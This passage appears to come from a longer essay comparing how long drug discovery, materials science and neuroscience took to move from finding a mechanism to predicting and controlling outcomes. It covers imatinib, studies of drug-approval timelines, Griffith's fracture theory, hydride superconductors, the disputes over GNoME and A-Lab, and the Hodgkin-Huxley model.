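Imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a disease with a single cause, in which the bone marrow makes too many white blood cells. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an unusually small chromosome in patients' cancer cells. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that it forms when chromosomes 9 and 22 swap segments. By 1985 researchers had found that the swap joins two genes, BCR and ABL, and that the cancer cells make a single protein from the fused genes.

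ABL is a kinase, an enzyme that changes the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. A healthy cell switches it on and off, but the fused version stays on, so the cell keeps dividing. In 1990 researchers put the fused gene into the bone marrow of mice, and the mice developed a similar leukaemia. This was strong evidence that the fused protein causes the disease.

Chemists at the company Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, were looking for kinase blockers in general. They started from a compound that had blocked a different kinase in screening, and altered it piece by piece. Adding one small chemical group removed most of its effect on the original kinase but kept its effect on ABL. In 1996 the oncologist Brian Druker and colleagues reported that the final molecule, imatinib, killed leukaemia cells with the fused protein and spared most normal ones. In the first patient trial,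 which began in 1998, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients in the early phase of the disease who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The FDA approved imatinib in May 2001.

As with captopril, a detailed picture of the target came after the drug. A crystal structure published in 2000 showed that imatinib binds to ABL in its inactive shape, which the chemists had not planned. The structure then helped them when the leukaemia returned in some patients because mutations had changed the pocket where imatinib fits. Researchers described the hardest of these mutations to treat in 2001, and in 2012 the FDA approved ponatinib, which chemists had designed to work despite it.

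Imatinib came 41 years after Nowell and Hungerford found the odd chromosome, 28 after Rowley explained it and 16 after the fused protein was identified. Nowell and Hungerford had described a pattern, but nobody had a protein to target until about 1985, so 16 years is the fairest figure for getting from a known cause to a drug designed to act on it. That is shorter than the 23 years between the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene and ivacaftor, or the 66 between Ingram's discovery and Casgevy. Chronic myeloid leukaemia was a favourable case, because one protein drives the disease in nearly every patient and has a pocket that a small molecule can fill, whereas most cancers depend on several mutations.

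### Timing 138 drugs

Two famous successes cannot show what is typical. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied all 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014, excluding diagnostic products and new versions of old drugs. Of these, 64 were small molecules from target-based discovery, 34 were phenotypic discoveries, and 40 were biologics (antibodies and other proteins made in living cells). For each drug, the researchers asked when research on its target began to grow rapidly and when that research matured.

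They measured this by counting papers about the target in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the running total:

log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the number at which the total would eventually level off, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint. The curve starts almost flat, climbs, and flattens again. McNamee and colleagues define "initiation" as the moment when it bends upwards most sharply and "established" as the moment when it bends over most sharply. For this formula, both lie at a fixed distance from the midpoint:

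initiation = t₀ − 1.317/r

established = t₀ + 1.317/r

A hypothetical target with a midpoint of 1990, a growth rate of 0.1 a year and an eventual total of 10,000 papers would reach initiation in about 1977, with 7 papers, and its established point in 2003, with about 1,430. Six-sevenths of its papers would still be to come. "Established" therefore means that the fastest proportional growth is over, not that scientists have finished with the target or fully understand it.

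The method did not work for 17 of the phenotypic drugs, because nobody had clearly identified a target, or for another 19 drugs, because the papers did not follow the curve. For the remaining 102, the median initiation date of the target was 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point and 36 years to approval. The median time to the start of the first clinical trial was 28 years according to the paper's abstract and 29 according to its results section. The trials and the FDA's review, which people often blame for delays, took a median of only 8 years.

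None of the 102 drugs won approval before its target reached the established point. Drugs that entered trials after that point took 8.5 years on average to get through, against 11.5 for those that entered earlier. McNamee and colleagues suggest that by then the biology may no longer be too complex to work with, so companies can choose better targets and plan better trials. They warn that their data do not show that maturity causes success, and that they do not know how many drugs failed because the target was immature.

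A study of approved drugs also leaves out unfinished cases, which makes its median too short. In 1982 researchers found that altered RAS genes help to drive human cancers. The first drug to act directly on a RAS protein, sotorasib, reached the US market in 2021, 39 years later. When the drugs that McNamee and colleagues studied were winning approval, about 30 years had passed without such a drug, and many chemists thought RAS was impossible to target.

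Follow-on drugs, which act on a target that an earlier drug had already reached, also push the median up. They made up 49 of the 102 drugs, and their targets had a median initiation year of 1968, compared with 1978 for first-in-class drugs, which use a target or mechanism for the first time. So part of the 36 years reflects companies returning to old targets with better molecules rather than how long the first success took.

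The finding that no drug came before the established point is also weaker than it looks. The median target became established in about 2000, so most drugs approved between 2010 and 2014 would have come after that point whether or not they depended on knowledge of the target. The phenotypic drugs in the sample provide a rough check, because their discoverers did not need to know about the target. These drugs were also approved only after the established point, and two-thirds entered trials after it, much like the other drugs. A comparison with only 15 such drugs proves little, but it gives no sign that a lack of knowledge about the target had delayed the other drugs.

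*Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) supports that interpretation better. It examined a different set of drugs, also 138 in number, and linked them to broad fields such as monoclonal antibodies instead of single targets. Of the 65 phenotypic drugs, 44 won approval before the associated field was established, compared with only 10 of the 73 target-based drugs and biologics. On average, those 73 won approval 44 years after initiation, ten years later than the phenotypic drugs. This pattern is expected if people can find drugs by trial and error at any time but cannot use a mechanism until they understand it.

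Even here, McNamee and Ledley could not rule out that the influence runs the other way, with academics publishing less on a subject once drugs are close to approval. They also call the number of papers a crude measure of progress. Their method can date a field's maturity only after growth in its papers has slowed, and it gives no way to predict when that will happen. It could not place an established point for epigenetics, systems biology or synthetic biology, because papers in those fields were still multiplying.

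### Why other estimates are shorter

Two older estimates put the wait at 22 and 25 years. The longer one comes from Cockburn and Henderson's *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (1997), which traced the histories of 21 important drugs. According to McNamee and colleagues, these drugs reached patients between 1965 and 1992, an average of 25 years after the "key enabling discovery". For a target-based drug, that discovery was the first description of the mechanism, and for a phenotypic drug, it was the first report that a compound had the desired effect. McNamee and Ledley report a lag of 19 years for the same research, counting from publications on publicly funded discoveries.

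The 22-year estimate comes from Jörg Eder and two colleagues at Novartis, who studied the 113 first-in-class drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2013. They counted from the publication that made a dedicated drug project possible, usually one that identified the target or the first promising type of molecule, and deliberately left out earlier research. For imatinib, they started with the fused protein in 1985, not the small chromosome in 1960. For bevacizumab, an antibody that stops tumours from growing blood vessels, they started in 1983, when researchers purified the protein it blocks. Scientists had known since 1945 that tumours stimulate the growth of blood vessels. The FDA approved bevacizumab in 2004, so counting from 1945 would give 59 years instead of 21.

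Most of the gap between Eder's median of 22 years and McNamee and colleagues' 36 comes from the start date. McNamee's sample shared 40 drugs with Eder's and included 10 follow-ons to other drugs in it. For these 50 drugs, McNamee's initiation points fell an average of 12 years before Eder's starting publications. Adding 12 to 22 gives 34, close to 36, though this mixes an average with a median. For example, research on ivacaftor's target has an initiation point of 1976, when geneticists were starting to look for the chromosome region behind cystic fibrosis. Ivacaftor took 36 years from that date, but 23 from the discovery of the gene.

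Eder's figure is therefore the better guide to the time between finding a target and having an approved drug, whereas McNamee and colleagues' figure includes the search for the target. Neither starts from a milestone as strict as mechanistic prediction, since a company can begin work on a target long before anyone can reliably predict the effect of blocking it with a drug.

### Did knowing the mechanism help?

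All these times are for drugs that succeeded, however they were discovered, so they don't show whether knowing a drug's mechanism makes success more likely. By the 1990s most of the industry had bet that it does. From the mid-1980s, gene cloning made it possible to produce human proteins in quantity, and companies moved much of their research from phenotypic to target-based methods.

Swinney and Anthony's *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011) seemed to show that target-based discovery was doing badly. Of the 259 new drugs the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008, 75 were first-in-class. Among these, 28 small molecules came from phenotypic screening and only 17 from target-based discovery, even though the industry had concentrated on targets. The paper suggested that companies were choosing targets without thinking enough about exactly how a drug should act on them, and that this might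 partly explain why drug research had become less productive. Project Syndicate's *Old Methods for New Drugs* illustrates the point by noting that a list of a watch's parts does not explain how it keeps time.

Eder and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result. They credited 78 of their 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based discovery and 33 to other methods, with two left over. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team classified biologics. Swinney and Anthony put their 25 biologics in a separate group. Eder's team counted nearly all biologics as target-based, reasoning that anyone who makes an antibody against a chosen protein has a hypothesis about that protein. If Swinney and Anthony had counted theirs as target-based too, they would have had 42 target-based drugs instead of 17, compared with 28 phenotypic ones.

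The teams also defined phenotypic screening differently. Swinney and Anthony included almost every small molecule that researchers had found without a target. Eder's team used the term only for tests of many, mostly random compounds, and found only eight such drugs. In 25 other cases, researchers had started from a substance whose effects they already knew, such as the active ingredient of a medicinal plant. The narrower definition does not change the target-based total, but it shows that most of the phenotypic successes came from following up old observations, which a company cannot get more of by screening more compounds.

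The period studied also matters, because drugs take so long to develop. Eder's team added the five years from 2009 to 2013, when most first-in-class drugs were target-based. Nearly all the drugs found without a target originated before 1985. So Swinney and Anthony were comparing an old method that had decades of leads in progress with a new one whose first projects were only beginning to finish.

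Sadri's count gives target-based discovery by far the smallest share. *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and concluded that only 9.4 per cent of approved small-molecule drugs came from target-based tests. *Types is Types* (2023), a blog post, quotes a summary by the drug chemist Derek Lowe that gives slightly different numbers, 123 of 1,144 drugs, or 10.8 per cent. *Rethinking Target-Based Drug Discovery*, in the trade publication Technology Networks, mentions both a figure of about 9 per cent and one of 69 per cent, which matches Eder's count. The two percentages can both be right because they cover different sets of drugs. Sadri's total includes drugs from long before anyone could clone a protein and drugs that were not the first of their kind, but it excludes biologics.

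The age of the older drugs cannot explain everything. According to Lowe's summary, Sadri found that the target-based share of new approvals grew over the years but did not exceed the phenotypic share in any year. Eder's team found that target-based drugs led in almost every year from 2003. Biologics account for part of this disagreement, and so does Sadri's strict rule that a drug counts as target-based only if researchers found it purely through tests on a target. Many drugs fit neither category well. The scientists who found ivacaftor tested compounds on living cells, which sounds phenotypic, but they knew which protein they wanted to repair. Captopril came from reasoning about an enzyme, yet *From Animal Poisons and Venoms to Medicines* lists it as the first approved drug based on an animal toxin.

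Sadri also argues that even drugs from target-based tests often work partly through effects on molecules other than their intended target. Imatinib, for example, blocks several kinases besides ABL. One of them drives a rare tumour of the digestive tract, so doctors now use imatinib for that cancer too.

The number of rationally designed drugs in Eder's data is a better measure of the move to designed control than any of these totals. Of the 45 small molecules that the team classed as target-based, only six came from rational design, the method that produced captopril. Another 21 came from screening, and 18 came from modifying compounds that researchers already knew to act on the target or a related one. Pharmacologists had shown by 1981 that they could design a drug from a mechanism, but three decades later they were still finding most of their new drugs in other ways. They usually used the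 mechanism to decide where to search, then found the molecule by trial and error.

The best evidence that this narrower search saves time is that the target-based drugs in Eder's study took a median of 20 years, while the others took 25. Most of the gap arose after the patent, when target-based drugs needed 8 years and the others 16. But the study's design may have produced some of the gap. Almost all the drugs found without a target had origins before 1985, so those approved in 1999 or later must have taken more than 14 years. A target-based project that began in 1995 could appear in the data only if it finished within 18 years.

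The counts leave out the number of attempts, so they can't show which method succeeds more often. Suppose, for illustration, that Swinney and Anthony's 17 target-based drugs came from 1,000 projects and their 28 phenotypic ones from 500. The success rates would be 1.7 and 5.6 per cent. If the phenotypic drugs had taken 5,000 projects, their rate would be 0.6 per cent and the ranking would reverse. Companies rarely publish their failures, and the projects behind the two groups began in different decades.

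Captopril is a rare case with recorded results for both screening existing chemicals and designing new ones. Testing thousands of off-the-shelf chemicals produced nothing, while about 60 designed ones produced a drug. But the Lasker Foundation quotes Cushman and Ondetti as saying that many other approaches that looked equally rational had failed, and that they had been lucky to work on one that succeeded.

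## How long did materials science take?

Metalworkers, like the doctors who gave opium, got good results for thousands of years without knowing why their methods worked. A smith knew that red-hot steel plunged into water became hard and brittle, and that gentle reheating made it tougher. In the 1780s French chemists showed that soft iron, steel and cast iron differ because of carbon, but nobody could calculate a bar's strength from its carbon content. How long prediction took depended on the property. Researchers could predict how glass breaks well before they understood how metals bend, and could predict new compounds only much later.

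### Steel by recipe

In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced a way to make cheap steel by blowing air through molten iron. The oxygen burned off carbon and silicon, and the heat this released kept the metal liquid without extra fuel. Ironmasters who bought licences got brittle metal, because their iron contained phosphorus and Bessemer's happened to contain very little. Chemists soon identified phosphorus as the cause, but a remedy took more than 20 years. In the late 1870s the cousins Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist reasoned that burning phosphorus forms an acidic oxide, which an alkaline furnace lining and added lime should absorb. Their method worked, so steelmakers could control the chemistry of steelmaking by design before anyone knew why steel is strong.

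In 1863 Henry Clifton Sorby, a scientist in Sheffield, began polishing pieces of iron and steel, etching them with acid and examining them under a microscope. He saw that the metal is made of interlocking crystals, whose kind and arrangement depend on the metal's composition and treatment. Metallurgists could now describe what a recipe did to the inside of a bar, though few adopted the method before the 1880s.

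### Why glass breaks

The first successful theory of fracture began with a problem in metal machine parts. In *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* (1920), Griffith wanted to know how much scratches weaken parts that carry repeated loads. Engineers assumed that a part breaks when the stress, or force per unit area, exceeds a limit at any point. Calculations suggested that an ordinary scratch multiplies the local stress by two to six, however small the scratch is. But in most published tests, surface damage reduced strength by less than 20 per cent, and smaller scratches did less harm.

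Griffith compared energies instead. A stretched sheet stores energy like a spring. When a crack in it grows, the material on either side relaxes and releases some of that energy, but the new surfaces cost energy because bonds have to break. Suo (2016), in *The Griffith Paper*, a set of lecture notes, gives the total change for a sheet of unit thickness as

U = 4aγ − πσ²a²/E

Here 2a is the length of the crack, σ is the stress, γ is the energy needed to create each unit of surface area, and E is the stiffness of the material. The cost rises in proportion to the crack's length and the energy released rises with its square, so a long enough crack will keep growing by itself. The tipping point comes where lengthening the crack slightly leaves U unchanged, which means that 4γ − 2πσ²a/E = 0. The breaking stress is therefore

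σ = √(2Eγ/πa)

For glass with a stiffness of 70 gigapascals, a surface energy of 1 joule per square metre and a crack with a half-length a of 1 micrometre, the formula gives a strength of about 210 megapascals. A common rough estimate for the strength of perfect bonds is a tenth of the stiffness, or 7,000 megapascals. A flaw too small to see can therefore make glass more than 30 times weaker than that estimate. The largest crack determines the strength, which halves if that crack becomes four times as long.

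Griffith tested the formula by cracking glass bulbs and bursting them with internal pressure. The longest crack, at 22.6 millimetres, was about six times as long as the shortest. The formula implies that the bulb with the shortest crack should be 2.4 times as strong as the bulb with the longest, and it was. They burst at 6.0 and 2.5 megapascals respectively. Griffith also used the mechanism to predict an extreme case correctly. He reasoned that very thin fibres have no room for large flaws and should be much stronger than thick ones. Fibres about 3 micrometres across turned out to be some 20 times as strong as rods 1 millimetre across.

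The match was less exact than Griffith believed. He reported that measured strengths averaged 10 per cent below the theoretical value, but Suo points out that Griffith's printed formula mistakenly contained an extra factor. Without it, his own figure for the surface energy gives a predicted strength only a little over half of what he measured. He was still right about how strength depends on crack length, which is what engineers needed to work out how large a flaw a brittle object can tolerate.

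The formula fails badly for metals. It predicts that a steel plate with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, a surface energy of 1 joule per square metre and a crack with a half-length of 1 millimetre will break at 11 megapascals, a small fraction of the stress that ordinary structural steel withstands with such a crack. The metal around the crack tip stretches before it breaks, which absorbs far more energy than creating the surface does. Around 1950 George Irwin and Egon Orowan replaced the surface energy in the theory with a much larger value that includes the stretching. Engineers have to measure that value for each metal. The metallurgist Knott (2015), in *phenomena of rupture and flow in solids*, traces every attempt to quantify the fracture strength of real materials back to Griffith's paper.

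### Why metals bend

Griffith's theory also did not explain why metals stretch under such low stresses. A metal crystal changes shape when one layer of atoms slides over the next. In 1926 Yakov Frenkel calculated the force needed to slide a whole layer at once, and it was thousands of times what soft, pure crystals withstand. In 1934 Geoffrey Taylor, Michael Polanyi and Orowan independently proposed that crystals contain dislocations, lines along which an extra half-layer of atoms ends. A dislocation lets a layer slide one row at a time rather than all at once, as a person can shift a heavy carpet by pushing a wrinkle across it.

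The idea explained many old recipes. Hammering cold metal hardens it because the dislocations multiply and tangle, and alloying hardens it because foreign atoms and small particles get in their way. It also produced numbers. In 1948 Orowan showed that the stress needed to push a dislocation between hard particles is roughly

τ = Gb/L

G is the metal's resistance to shearing, b is the distance the atoms slip, and L is the gap between particles. For aluminium, with G at 26 gigapascals, b at 0.29 nanometres and particles 50 nanometres apart, the result is about 150 megapascals. Halving the gap doubles the result. A metallurgist could now predict the effect of finer particles before making the alloy, but not which heat treatment would produce them.

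In 1956 Peter Hirsch, Robert Horne and Michael Whelan at Cambridge became the first to see dislocations move, using an electron microscope to watch them in thin aluminium foil. Walter Bollmann in Geneva imaged dislocations in steel the same year. The theory had by then been useful for two decades. Counting from Sorby's first micrographs, metallurgists took 71 years to find the mechanism, 85 to make quantitative predictions like Orowan's, and 93 to observe the mechanism directly.

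### Calculating materials from their electrons

Dislocation theory starts from a crystal that already exists. To predict a new one, researchers have to work out how its electrons hold the atoms together. Physicists had the equations by the late 1920s but could not solve them for most real materials, because a full description covers the positions of all the electrons at once. For ten electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction, that takes 10³⁰ numbers. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that a system's lowest energy depends only on the density of electrons at each point. Describing the density on the same grid takes 1,000 numbers. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Sham turned this result into a practical method, density functional theory.

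The computer starts with a guess at the electron density, works out the forces on each electron, solves for the electrons' states, and adds them up to get a new density. It repeats this until the density stops changing. The result is the energy of one arrangement of atoms, and comparing arrangements shows which is the most stable. The part of the energy that comes from the way electrons avoid one another has no known exact formula. *Superconducting hydrides under pressure* (Pickard, Errea and Eremets, 2019) explains that the method spread only once researchers had reliable approximations for this part.

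Early predictions of unmade materials had mixed results. In 1989 Amy Liu and Marvin Cohen calculated that a compound of carbon and nitrogen would resist compression about as well as diamond, and laboratories tried to make it throughout the 1990s without an accepted success. Pickard and colleagues date practical searches for unknown structures to 2006, when programs began to generate many random arrangements of atoms and let each one settle into a nearby low-energy state.

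### Hydrogen sulfide

The best-known success of such searches is a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance below a critical temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury at 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it by showing that atomic vibrations can bind electrons into pairs. Neil Ashcroft argued in 1968 that hydrogen, whose light atoms vibrate fast, should superconduct at high temperatures if compressed into a metal. In 2004 he suggested that hydrogen-rich compounds might do the same at lower pressures.

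In 2014 Li and colleagues predicted that hydrogen sulfide, H₂S, would superconduct at up to 80 kelvin under about 1.6 million atmospheres. According to *Clathrate metal superhydrides under high-pressure conditions*, chemists had neglected the compound because they expected it to break down into hydrogen and sulfur. Drozdov, Eremets and colleagues (2015), in *Conventional superconductivity at 203 K at high pressures*, chose it partly because of Li's prediction and partly because it is easy to handle. Samples they kept cold behaved roughly as Li's team had calculated, but those they let warm up under pressure superconducted at much higher temperatures. Their first report, *Conventional superconductivity at 190 K at high pressures*, came out in December 2014, and the following year they confirmed a critical temperature of 203 kelvin (−70 °C), compared with the previous record of 164 kelvin.

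Theory only partly led experiment here, although *Room Temperature Superconductivity Revolution* (2018) presents this as a case where it did. The experimenters were testing a forecast for H₂S, but the record came from a different compound, H₃S, which formed when the H₂S broke down. Another group had separately calculated critical temperatures of about 160 and 190 kelvin for two forms of H₃S, and Drozdov and colleagues used that work to interpret their results. The calculation was still a correct mechanistic prediction about a material nobody had knowingly made, and it came 50 years after Hohenberg and Kohn's proof and 57 years after the theory of superconductivity.

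Many similar forecasts failed or remain untested. Before 2014, calculations had predicted superconductivity at 50 to 235 kelvin in many hydrogen-rich compounds, but experimenters had found it at no more than 17 kelvin. Aluminium hydride did not superconduct at about 20 kelvin as predicted; the calculation had treated the hydrogen atoms' large vibrations too simply. *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025) counts thousands of computational discoveries of such compounds and only dozens of experimental ones. Few laboratories can reach the necessary pressures, and Pickard and colleagues suspect that the forecasts are also biased. The most stable structures tend to be poor superconductors, so a team that stops searching when it sees an exciting result may have missed the structure that would form.

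Hydrogen sulfide is not yet an example of designed control, because a speck of material between two diamonds at over a million atmospheres is no use for power lines. The theory also doesn't cover all superconductors. Experimenters discovered the copper-based kind in 1986 without any prediction, and 33 years later Pickard and colleagues wrote that physicists still lacked a theory of it.

### 381,000 predicted crystals

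Two papers published together in November 2023 seemed to speed up both prediction and manufacture. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described GNoME, a set of neural networks from Google DeepMind that estimate a crystal's energy much faster than density functional theory can. The networks picked promising candidates, and the team checked them with density functional theory and retrained the networks on the results. After six rounds, more than 80 per cent of the networks' picks passed the check, up from less than 6 per cent.

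A compound is "stable" here if no mixture of competing materials with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Suppose elements A and B have energy 0 and the compound AB has an energy of −1 unit per atom. A mixture of A and AB with three A atoms for every B has an energy of −0.5 per atom. A new compound A₃B at −0.6 would be stable, but at −0.4 it would tend to separate into A and AB. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to previously known materials. Of these, 381,000 were still stable when the comparison also included the other new structures. Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

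Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once. They picked ten entries at random and found a closely related known structure for every one. More than 18,000 entries contained radioactive elements, such as actinium, that do not occur in usable amounts. Their most serious objection was that the calculations leave out disorder, because they apply to absolute zero and put each element in its own place in the crystal. At the temperatures at which chemists make these compounds, similar elements such as terbium and samarium usually mix at random, often producing a variant of a known material. Google DeepMind stood by its paper.

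*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) partly supports both sides. Among 5,000 published GNoME entries, only 3.6 per cent used a combination of elements found in any compound in the main experimental database since 1980, but 76.8 per cent had a familiar ratio of atoms. These entries are a curated sample, so they may overstate how new the full set of predictions is.

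The second paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), described A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley for making such materials. Robots mix and heat powders, and software identifies the product from how it scatters X-rays. If a recipe fails, the software proposes another. The team reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

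Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds A-Lab had been trying to make. The software had looked for evidence that each target was present without properly ruling out known alternatives. Chemistry World reports that Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, responded to an earlier version of the criticism by agreeing that a person could analyse the samples better. But he said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

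In a 2026 *Author Correction*, the team reported that checking the data by hand had confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and left four inconclusive, which made the total 36 of 57 targets. It also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The correction doesn't settle the dispute about disorder, because the team counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes and Leeman and colleagues do not. Robots ran the laboratory for 17 days and often made something close to the target, but the work did not show that they could discover materials.

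### From a stable crystal to one in a flask

Chemists have since tested how often a predicted compound forms. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to make 34 three-element compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so, by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Eight formed an ordered structure at the intended composition, and three of those turned out to be in the literature already. Ten others formed disordered versions and eleven separated into several substances. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

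Success depends heavily on how researchers choose their targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that an earlier team, Gautier and colleagues, made 15 of 16 predicted compounds by staying within one family whose chemistry was well understood. Another team attempted 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. In their own results, Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three checks would have identified the successful targets: a low predicted chance of disorder, a lower energy than competing materials, and a structure that stays stable in simulated vibrations. Eight of the 11 targets that passed all three checks formed, while none of the other 23 did. They derived this rule from the same 34 cases, so it needs a test on new ones.

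Even a correct calculation of stability doesn't account for how atoms get into place. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) describes a compound of copper, tin and selenium that should have been stable, but the synthesis produced a different structure because it formed more easily. Only 3 of the 34 compounds in the Florida team's arc-melting test were new by a strict standard, so a "stable" label in a database is best treated as a reason to try making the compound.

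### From the flask to the aeroplane

Metallurgists make better forecasts when they work with a few well-studied elements. Since about 1970 they have fitted energy formulas to measurements on simple alloys, then used computers to combine the formulas and predict which crystals will form in a more complicated alloy at each temperature. This method is called CALPHAD. The company QuesTek used it to design Ferrium S53, a steel for aircraft landing gear that resists corrosion without a toxic cadmium coating. The designers followed Orowan's formula, choosing ingredients and a heat treatment that would form tiny carbide particles to block dislocations.

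Work on S53 began around 1999, and a US Air Force training jet first flew with a part made from it in December 2010. A second QuesTek steel, Ferrium M54, took about seven years to qualify for the arresting hook of a Navy training jet. Both steels are clear cases of designed control, though they came more than 60 years after Orowan's formula. Much of the time went into producing large batches and measuring how much their properties varied, and a better design program would not have eliminated that work.

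Real parts also change with use. *Accelerating Materials Development via Automation, Machine Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2018) notes that theoretical predictions often assume ideal materials without defects. Defects matter in metal under repeated loads, Griffith's original problem, because a crack too short to break a part at once can lengthen slightly with every cycle. In the early 1960s Paul Paris and colleagues found a simple rule that relates this growth to the change in stress at the crack's tip, but engineers still have to measure its constants for each metal. Long-term forecasts of this kind are partly statistical, even when the mechanism is known.

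Heat causes slower changes. In the 1990s engineers developed steels with about 12 per cent chromium for hotter, more efficient power stations. In short tests they were very strong, because fine particles blocked the dislocations. After tens of thousands of hours some weakened much faster than the early results had suggested, because a different compound, called Z-phase, had slowly grown and used up the particles. Metallurgists could explain the failure with a theory that was already half a century old, but they had not predicted it. Laboratories therefore still run very long tests. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science kept one steel specimen under load for more than 40 years, starting in 1969.

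## Why is neuroscience taking so long?

By 1952 neuroscientists could calculate how fast a signal travels along a nerve fibre, 14 years before geneticists finished deciphering the genetic code. But in 2026 neuroscientists still could not predict what a tiny worm would do next from a complete map of its nervous system. They achieved mechanistic prediction early for a single cell, and have since been trying to achieve it for cells that work together.

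### The nerve impulse

In 1791 Luigi Galvani attributed the twitching of dissected frogs' legs to "animal electricity". In 1849 Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of the signal in a frog's nerve and got 24.6 to 38.4 metres per second. According to *Conduction in cardiac tissue. Historical reflections*, many biophysicists in the 1930s still thought the signal was chemical and the electrical changes were a side effect. In 1939 Alan Hodgkin showed that changing the electrical resistance outside a nerve fibre changed the signal's speed, which was strong evidence that electric current carries the signal forward.

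Hodgkin then worked with Andrew Huxley on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is wide enough to hold an electrode. A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the voltage across the fibre's membrane. The two men used an electronic circuit to hold that voltage at a chosen level while they measured the current. By replacing the sodium in the surrounding seawater, they could separate the current of sodium ions from that of potassium ions. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, combined their measurements in one equation:

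I = C(dV/dt) + gₖn⁴(V − Vₖ) + gₙₐm³h(V − Vₙₐ) + gₗ(V − Vₗ)

I is the total current through a patch of membrane, and V is the voltage across it, relative to its resting level. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor with capacitance C. The other three terms are the currents carried by potassium ions, sodium ions and other ions that leak through. Each of these currents equals a conductance, which measures how easily the ions cross, multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which that current would stop (Vₖ, Vₙₐ or Vₗ).

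The constants gₖ and gₙₐ are the largest possible conductances for potassium and sodium. The variables n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 and set how much of each maximum is in use. For example, n follows the rule

dn/dt = αₙ(1 − n) − βₙn

where the rates αₙ and βₙ depend only on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested picturing potassium as crossing only where four particles are all in position. If each is in position with probability n, all four are with probability n⁴. At rest n was 0.315, so potassium conductance was about 1 per cent of its maximum. After the largest voltage change in one experiment n reached 0.961, which gives 85 per cent.

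The equation also explains the impulse. A small rise in voltage increases m, which lets sodium in, and the sodium raises the voltage further. More slowly, h falls and shuts off the sodium, while n rises and lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down.

Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted their constants to experiments in which they controlled the voltage, so no impulse was travelling. They then calculated how fast an impulse should travel. They guessed a speed and solved the equation step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage headed towards infinity, and only the correct speed brought it back to its resting value. For a fibre whose width and electrical resistance they had measured, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2, so the prediction was 11 per cent too low.

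This was a mechanistic prediction, made 161 years after Galvani's report, even though part of the mechanism was still unknown. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* notes that nobody then knew how thick the membrane was, what it consisted of or how ions got through it. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the formulas for n, m and h to fit the data, and warned that their picture of moving particles was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". Biologists later showed that the ions pass through protein channels. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that the 1952 papers never mention these channels. Like the chemists who designed captopril, Hodgkin and Huxley were right about the parts that mattered for their prediction.

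They also had an unusually convenient subject. The squid fibre has only two main voltage-controlled currents, and an experimenter can hold the voltage still and study each current separately. Nobody can do this with a circuit, because it has many kinds of neuron, each neuron's input is the output of others, and researchers can usually record only some of them. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, reports that in the worst case, the number of experiments needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every possible combination of 302 neurons would take about 8 × 10⁹⁰ experiments. Real circuits may be much easier than the worst case, but researchers cannot know in advance which experiments they can skip.

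### A worm with 302 neurons

The most common sex of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of these neurons, traced from electron microscope images of thin slices of worm. Biologists have used it to work out some reflexes, such as how the worm backs away from a touch on the head.

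A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but often not what a connection does. Suppose neuron A excites both B and C, and B also connects to C. If B excites C, then C will respond strongly to A. If B inhibits C, then C may respond only briefly or not at all. The diagram is the same in both cases. It also leaves out how strong each connection is and how each neuron responds to its inputs. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to, and these can change how a whole circuit behaves, for instance when an animal is hungry.

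In 2023, researchers at Princeton University stimulated worm neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The signals differed from what the anatomy predicts, partly because some chemicals drift between neurons that aren't directly connected.

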